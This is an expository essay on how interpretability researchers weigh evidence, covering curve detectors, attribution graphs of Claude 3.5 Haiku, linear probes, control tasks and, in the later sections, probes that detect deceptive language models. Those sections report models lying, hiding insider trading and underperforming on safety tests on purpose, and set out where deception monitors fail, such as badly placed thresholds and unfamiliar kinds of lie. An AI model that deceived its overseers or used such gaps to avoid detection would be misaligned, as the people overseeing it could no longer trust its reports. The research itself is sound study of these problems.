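The best-known attempt to establish what a few units mean is *Curve Detectors*, published in Distill in 2020. It reports neurons that detect curves in every vision model its researchers had explored in detail. They studied these neurons closely because interpretability researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. If every neuron had a meaning and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, people might eventually reverse-engineer a whole network.

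Most of the work was on InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues did not rest the case on feature visualization alone. In *Zoom In*, an overview from the same year, they set out several other arguments:

- The photographs that activate a curve unit most strongly contain curves at the orientation in its visualization.
- Simple curves drawn by a program also activate the unit, and its response weakens as the curve turns away from that orientation.
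- As an image rotates, one curve unit falls silent and another, tuned to the next orientation, takes over.
- The weights leading into the unit show how it combines simpler line detectors from earlier layers into a curve.
- Units in later layers use the curve units to detect more complicated shapes, such as circles.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network.

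The claim that the unit detects curves was checked in many ways, as the omega-minus photograph was, and the checks would fail for different reasons. A quirk of the optimizer could produce a misleading visualization, but it would not affect how the unit responds to photographs. An unrepresentative collection of photographs would not affect the unit's response to drawn curves. The checks are not completely independent, since the same researchers interpreted all of them. Curves are also unusually easy to test, because a program can draw one at any angle and radius, whereas nobody knows how to vary the sarcasm in a sentence by a precise amount.

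The curve work left many neighbouring neurons unexplained. Gorton (2024) revisited InceptionV1 using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a larger set. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features, so for those neurons at least, the feature was a better unit to interpret than the neuron.

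### Clear pictures that misled

One test of a visualization is whether it helps people predict what the unit will do. Judy Borowski and colleagues tried this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They showed people reference images for a unit, asked which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly, and counted the right answers, as in a test of a probe. People did better than chance with synthetic reference images, and better still with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit.

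Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). They added circuits to a network that made its visualizations show arbitrary patterns while it still behaved normally on photographs. This works because an added circuit can detect differences between optimized images and photographs and treat the two differently. Such tampering would have to be deliberate, but they also found that unaltered networks process visualizations very differently from natural images. A visualization may therefore show how a unit behaves under conditions that never occur in use.

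Researchers who study language models usually collect the snippets of real text that activate a unit most strongly, rather than optimizing an input, and often call the collection a feature visualization too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined units in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They found that a unit's most activating sentences could suggest a single simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. The same happened with directions that combined several units.

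Suppose a unit responds to both dates and song titles. Its 20 strongest examples might all be dates in an encyclopedia and all be song titles in a collection of music reviews. A researcher using either dataset would see a consistent list and give the unit the wrong label. Repeating the search on the same dataset would not reveal the mistake, because it would produce the same list. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of English. They recommended testing any proposed meaning on several datasets.

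### How to build an attribution graph

The most elaborate pictures of single cases now come from attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A language model divides its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and other layers, made of neurons, process each position separately. Each position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates by addition.

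A diagram of the neurons would be hard to read, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neuron layers with features that are easier to interpret. A feature's activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, counted only if it exceeds a threshold. The feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later neuron layer. If **y** is the real output of a neuron layer and **ŷ** is the imitation, training minimizes

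sum over layers of |**ŷ** − **y**|² + a penalty for active features.

The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

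To study one prompt, the researchers correct these errors. They run the original model on it, record the difference between each imitated output and the real one, and add that difference back as an error node. They also copy and hold fixed the original's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors that keep its activations within a convenient range. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would produce it however poor the features were.

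Freezing these parts of the calculation also makes the connections between features linear. For a source *s* and a target *t*,

strength of the edge = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

The target's total input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of the edges leading into it. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature (activation 3, weight 0.4), 0.3 from an error node and −0.5 from another node, for a total of 3.0. Nobody can interpret the error node's contribution, but the graph shows its size.

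A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less important parts. They measure importance by following every path to the output. First they ignore the signs of the edges and convert them into shares of each target's input. In the invented case the absolute values add up to 4.0, so "Texas" provides half of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" provides 60% of the input to the final answer, and "Texas" also provides 20% directly, the total influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. In matrix form, with *A* containing the shares, the influence along paths of every length is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

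Pruning makes a graph readable at a measurable cost. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, counting anything pruned as an error. By this measure, the 27-node version, the easiest to take in, leaves out about two-fifths of that input.

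Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried grouping features automatically, but found no method that could make all the groupings they needed.

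Researchers also label the features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found that these labels can be unreliable when they studied addition. They could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active, which showed that some labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can run every possible sentence about Texas, so such mistakes are much harder to find in most graphs.

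### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the model reaches this answer by first identifying Texas or has memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

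In the graph, "Dallas" features activate a group of features related to Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. Both groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a "say Austin" group. The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so it contains both a two-step route and a shortcut.

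This describes the replacement model, which may work differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed feature activations in the original model and looked at how its answer changed. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

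They then suppressed the "Texas" group and activated features they had found with matching prompts about other places. The California features, for instance, came from a prompt about Oakland. The prompt about Dallas stayed the same throughout. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features activated in place of Texas | Multiplier | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
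| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

These answers are what one would expect if the model looks up the capital of whatever place the middle group of features represents. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not predict any of them. The California swap is the most famous but not the strongest evidence, because when the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features without replacing them, the model gave Sacramento a probability of 33%, just behind Albany's 34%. Atlanta was not among the leading answers in that run, so its appearance after the Georgia swap is harder to explain as a side effect of disrupting the model. Constantinople is even harder to explain this way.

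The swaps provide less evidence about the shortcut. Austin stopped being the top answer even though the "Dallas" features stayed active, so the shortcut could not keep it there under these conditions. But the researchers had multiplied the "Texas" features by −2, which gives them negative values they never have in normal use. This could push the model away from Austin more strongly than if the features were simply inactive. The swaps therefore show that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but not how much they contribute to it without intervention.

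Interventions give an attribution graph a kind of support that cloud-chamber photographs never had, because physicists could not replace the middle of a particle's track with part of another and see where the particle went next. Interventions are not all equally informative. The technique holds part of the model fixed at its altered values, so some effects on features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

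Ameisen and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, much as physicists doing a blind analysis fix their selection criteria before looking at the result. They were less strict about the layers in which they intervened, typically trying a range and using whichever produced the largest effect. This search will exaggerate a weak effect, but it is unlikely to make an arbitrary set of features cause a model to name the capital of the Byzantine Empire.

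The addition study shows the risk of reading too much into a single intervention. To the prompt "36+59=", the model normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98. This could mean that the remaining 9 took the place of the missing 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The first intervention alone would have given them no reason to doubt this explanation.

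### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their impression rather than a measured success rate, and they describe the published examples as a biased sample. Readers see the successes but not the roughly three failures for each one. Still, the Dallas graph was not a one-in-a-million find, as some bubble-chamber pictures were.

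Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model picked 1945 as the right year.

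Error nodes can hide just as much. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software, with the spelling and capitals scrambled, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This case is especially relevant to anyone studying how models handle disguised requests, but the transcoder learned its features from more typical text and reproduces the model's activations poorly on unusual text.

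A graph may also be clear because the method has removed steps. For a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it cannot show that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features in the longer one reinforced one another. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works. The time projection chamber had a similar problem, because a program could draw a smooth track that no particle had followed.

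Ameisen and colleagues measured the general accuracy of the graphs in two ways. First, they removed features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. Second, they made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and to the original. One layer later the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

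These measurements average over many features and prompts, so even the case for trusting the pictures depends partly on counts. A method with good average accuracy can still be wrong about a single prompt, such as the Dallas one, so checking a particular graph still requires an intervention on it.

### Improvements since March 2025

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to attribution graphs. For a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, the aim is to show why the model attended to the earlier name as well as what happened afterwards. The explanation still depends on how well the features represent the model's activations.

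Another approach avoids the replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces ACC++, a method for finding the signals that cause an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, to connect a particular pair of tokens. ACC++ extracts a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the original model, without interventions. Because it doesn't use a transcoder, it avoids reconstruction errors like those in Anthropic's graphs.

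Other researchers can now also make attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a software library that produces them for several models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. This makes it easier to find errors caused by one laboratory's software or by the habits of the people who label its features.

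Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a mechanism that earlier research had already identified. The antiproton group similarly compared its new peak with the one that ordinary protons made in the same apparatus. Without a known case, researchers can judge a graph only by whether it makes sense to them and whether its predictions come true.

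### Is qualitative evidence good enough?

Some researchers think interpretability should rely on this kind of evidence for now. In their March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become more quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells in cancer research. They also cite the discovery of spectral lines, the sharp lines of colour that a chemical element gives off or absorbs. They say the study of these lines only really became quantitative when Niels Bohr saw that the lines revealed the orbits of electrons.

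The cell is a better example than spectral lines, whose history also supports the view that researchers should start measuring before they understand what they are looking at. Anders Ångström had measured the wavelengths of many spectral lines by 1868, and in 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for those of hydrogen. When Bohr explained the hydrogen lines in 1913, he could test his theory severely because the measurements already existed.

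Lindsey and colleagues make a similar case for attribution graphs. They regard qualitative investigations as the best way to judge the method, just as people judge a microscope by what it allows them to discover. For example, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, but found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it had written any of that line.

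They checked this by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break. The probability of "habit" as the last word rose from 19% to 95%. In a related test, they suppressed the features for both words and activated features for "green". This made the model more likely to end the line with "green" only when they intervened at the line break. Someone who had started with a numerical score for improvised rhyming might never have looked at the line break. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a word or the transcoder had missed the features.

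Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued against relying on such evidence in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). They thought the field depended too much on intuition about individual examples, which had already led to misleading conclusions and an illusion of progress. They examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, and studies of what single neurons mean. The 2015 paper on deep visualization had recommended building intuition by watching a network's activations respond to live webcam video. Leavitt and Morcos accepted intuition as a starting point, but they wanted researchers to turn it into clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

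A neuron can have an obvious meaning but little importance to the network. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that how selectively a unit responds to one class of images is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. An attractive, accurate visualization of a very selective unit might therefore mislead anyone who takes it as an explanation of how the network classifies images.

Olah and Jermyn expect fields to become quantitative, and Leavitt and Morcos expect them to begin with intuition, so they disagree only over how much a researcher may claim in the meantime. The history of physics suggests that this depends on the kind of claim. Anderson could argue from one photograph that positrons existed, but he could not tell from it how common they were. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism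 operates in some contexts. The Dallas swaps support a claim of that kind, but a claim about how the model usually answers questions about capitals would need many more prompts. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it.

Even the smaller claim depends on the labels. Anderson could use the known range of protons in air to show that his particle was not a proton. An interpretability researcher who calls a group of features "Texas" usually relies on reading examples, and the addition study shows how easily that can lead to a wrong label. The researcher could test the label by writing down which sentences should activate the features and which should not, running several thousand of both through the model, and counting the mistakes. This test would satisfy Leavitt and Morcos, and the researcher could still keep the graph.

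## Probe accuracy and other dataset-wide measures

A researcher who counts a feature's mistakes over several thousand sentences is treating the feature as a classifier. With a probe, she works in the opposite order, first choosing a property and then searching for the combination of activations that best predicts it.

### Training and scoring a probe

Take the earlier example of 10,000 sentences labelled past or present. If **x** is the list of activations for a sentence and **w** is the probe's list of weights, their weighted sum is written **w** · **x**. A linear probe adds a constant *b* and uses the logistic function to turn the total into a probability:

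probability of "past" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w** · **x** + *b*))).

A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, a large positive total gives nearly 100%, and a large negative total gives nearly 0%. With weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and *b* = −1, the activations (2, 0, 1) give a total of 1 and a probability of 73%. The activations (0, 3, 0) give a total of −1 and a probability of 27%.

Training adjusts **w** and *b* to minimize the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The penalty −ln(*p*) is 0.31 when *p* is 73% and 1.31 when it is 27%. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers usually also penalize large values in **w** so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in the training sentences.

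Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compare this method with an even simpler one in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They average the activations for each of the two classes and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction without any training.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags as positive, and the detection rate (called sensitivity in earlier sections) is the share of positive examples that it flags. All three depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

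Suppose a probe scores three deceptive replies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six replies correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises that to five without changing the scores.

A good probe score is seldom due to chance. If a probe labels 1,900 of 2,000 held-out sentences correctly, and guessing would get about 1,000 right with a standard deviation of 22, the surplus is 40 standard deviations. The size of the surplus does not show its cause, as with a surplus of events over a badly estimated background in physics. The probe may have learned to compute the property from information about individual words, or the activations may contain the property without the network using it.

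### Random labels as a null test

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them. A probe could succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They define

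selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Small network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one of these probes over another. The control task shows that the larger probes can memorize almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so their high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

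Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

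The control task is a null test, like Bothe and Kolhörster's count of marks slightly too far apart to be coincidences, but subtracting the control accuracy has a less exact meaning. Accidental coincidences add to the real ones, so a physicist can subtract them to leave the real ones. A probe could get the same word right by memorizing it or by reading its grammar, so a selectivity of 26 does not mean that 26% of the answers came from grammar.

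Other researchers have objected to the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorization, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags measure only the probe, because the activations may contain the information needed to learn those tags.

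These objections have led to better controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

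### Information the network does not need

Even a very selective probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether this means the network needs the property for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the answers.

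They then probed for tense using other sentences. In one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on a network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% of the time on one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy therefore did not indicate whether tense was useful in training.

Part of the explanation was that the networks began with a list of numbers for each word. An earlier program had learned these lists from large amounts of text, and they already contained information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues used random numbers instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% for the past-tense network and 63.8% for the other. Both figures are still above 50% and almost equal.

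Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* later in half of the strings, chosen at random, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. They concluded that probes should not be used to identify what a network relies on, and that failing to find a property can be more informative than finding it.

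To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Bajwa and Poesio tested directions for deception this way in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They found directions using logistic regression and the difference of averages, and both methods separated honest from deceptive text perfectly (AUROC 1.000) on held-out examples like those in training. They then added each direction to the model's activations while it read an honest dialogue, and asked it whether the assistant in the dialogue was being deceptive. They measured the change in its answer on a scale where 1 is the normal gap between honest and deceptive dialogues. At the same strength, the difference-of-averages direction moved the answer by 1.53, while the logistic-regression direction moved it by 0.13.

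So two perfect detectors of the same property had very different effects on the model. Even the stronger direction did little to make the model deceive, though it had a much larger effect on how the model judged a dialogue. When the model wrote its own replies in unfamiliar scenarios, their deceptiveness ratings moved by at most 1.4 points on a 1-to-10 scale.

### A probe for deception

Someone who only wants to detect deception may not need to know whether the model uses the direction. They hope a probe can flag a deceptive reply even when the text looks innocent. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, proposed a widely copied design in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025).

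Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model. Each training pair has two versions of the same exchange, with an instruction to be honest at the start of one and deceptive at the start of the other. The user asks for a fact, and the reply is a true statement with its last five words missing, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply is identical in both versions, so any difference in the model's activations on it comes from the instruction. The researchers hoped this difference would represent the intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

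They tested the probe in very different settings. In some, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. In others, which they called Roleplaying, it played a character with a reason to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the reported detection rate as at least 96%, with 1% false positives.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores each token, and a reply's score is the average of its token scores. The threshold should be the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed, but the code used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed across all those replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

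Suppose, for example, that 95 honest replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while five others have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short replies supply 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or about 0.3%, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. But all five would exceed that threshold, making the real false-positive rate 5% of replies rather than 1%. A threshold that low would also catch more lies.

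### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Bajwa and Poesio used the same training design on their smaller model and found that the probes' performance depended heavily on the kind of deception. The best AUROC was 0.992 on a test set called AI Liar, where, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the earlier instructions differ. On Roleplaying, where the replies themselves differ, the best was 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio think model size explains this gap, but they did not run their own version on a larger model.

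Results from Cooney and colleagues give some support to this explanation. They instructed 31 models with publicly available weights to lie and found that Apollo's probe generally worked better on more capable models. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that the probe does not flag. The median across models was 0.84.

They also trained models to lie without any instruction in the conversation. One, for example, assumed that the user was female, used this when translating into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that these models were lying, they kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed that the model knew the truth. Across 13 such models, Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.85 when the original models were told to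 lie.

The median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold was in the wrong place. If the probe flags 1% of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that it catches about 5% of the lies. A lower threshold would catch more, but choosing it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, which a developer looking for unknown deception does not have.

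The best detector in this test, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was another language model that read the written reasoning. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the lie was visible in the reasoning.

More varied training data may help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean test sets became fragile when the data changed. Probes trained on text in several styles had an average AUROC between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles left out of training. Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data rather than to a limit of linear probes. But a new style of writing is a smaller change than a new reason for lying, so *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) test probes on separate types of lie. These include claiming to be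 human, keeping a secret about the user, and giving a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer could help someone make a weapon.

All these figures also depend on whether the examples labelled as deceptive really are. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can yet be confident of this. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model playing a liar may simply be following instructions, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. Some labels also seem to be plain mistakes. Cooney and colleagues checked one popular set of supposed lies, in which a model answers exam questions wrongly under pressure. Their automated checker disputed the official correct answer in 34% of cases, so even a perfect lie detector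 would do badly on this test.

Researchers who build deception probes have no supply of undisputed deception to match the ordinary protons on which the antiproton group checked its apparatus.

### A hundred deceptive transcripts in a million

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect few positive cases at the threshold someone would use in practice. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and compared the agents' reports with what the agents had done. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. At a threshold allowing 1% false positives, it caught seven of the deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

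Even a 1% false-positive rate allows more false alarms than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn rather than per run. Runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of that length would have a 15% chance of at least one. However, their probe read the activations of a second model processing the transcripts, and a probe on the deceptive model itself might do better.

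Now suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe that really does detect 95% of deception with 1% false positives. It will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of the alarms are false. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that labeled every transcript honest would be 99.99% accurate without detecting any dishonest ones.

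The probe is still useful as a filter. It narrows a million transcripts to about 10,000, and a flagged transcript is 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random. But for half of the flagged transcripts to be deceptive, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below even one in 10,000, the company would need to run the probe on about 30,000 transcripts known to be honest and have it flag none of them.

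It could instead apply a second test to everything the probe flags, much as the antiproton group added counters. If the second test performs equally well and its errors are independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Independence is difficult to achieve, because an honest conversation about a novel with a lying narrator might well set off both tests.

### Scores for features and circuits

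Researchers also use dataset-wide measures to compare methods for finding features and mechanisms. Sparse probing, for example, tests the features of sparse autoencoders like those Gorton used on InceptionV1. A researcher trains a probe on a few of these features and compares its score with that of a probe trained on the original activations. If the autoencoder has isolated a concept in a single feature, a probe on that feature alone should score almost as well as one on the whole layer.

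The choice of dataset strongly affects such comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study in sparse probing, every score on one dataset is at least 0.99, which leaves almost no room for one method to beat another. On a different dataset, the scores range from 0.551 to 0.856.

One of the two tracks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), is about finding where a network stores a variable that matters for a task. The test is to change the proposed variable and count how often the output changes as expected. For prompts like the one about Dallas, this would mean replacing the stored state with another and counting how often the model names the new state's capital. This count answers the objection of Ravichander and colleagues, because it measures whether the network uses the information, not only whether the information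 can be read out.

On this track, sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction whose replacement has the expected effect. It had the advantage of labelled examples of the variable, while an autoencoder learns its features without them. The result is evidence against using autoencoders to locate a variable that researchers can already name, but weaker evidence about their value for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

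The other track concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see how much of the network's performance survives. A common measure is

faithfulness = (*C* − *E*) / (*N* − *E*),

where *N* is the whole network's score on the task, *C* is the score with only the circuit working, and *E* is the score with everything disabled. If these are 4.0, 3.4 and 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.0 / 3.6, or 83%.

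A circuit that contains the entire network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. The metric described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, is therefore the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method scores well if even its small circuits preserve most of the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues had found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to switch off worked best. Competition entrants improved on the circuits by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contribution was unstable.

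Faithfulness in this sense is weaker than the kind Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. They compare activations at every layer, whereas this score compares only the final output, so it could not distinguish the two programs for adding up whole numbers. The score also depends on how researchers disable a component. They may set it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on another prompt, and the same circuit can score differently with each method.

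### What an average can hide

When Bajwa and Poesio combined their two unfamiliar test sets, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.722. It scored above 0.95 on AI Liar and 0.706 on Roleplaying. The combined figure is close to the lower one because Roleplaying has 742 examples and AI Liar only 54. Someone who saw only the combined figure would think the probe was mediocre at detecting deception in general, when it is excellent at detecting one kind and poor at detecting another.

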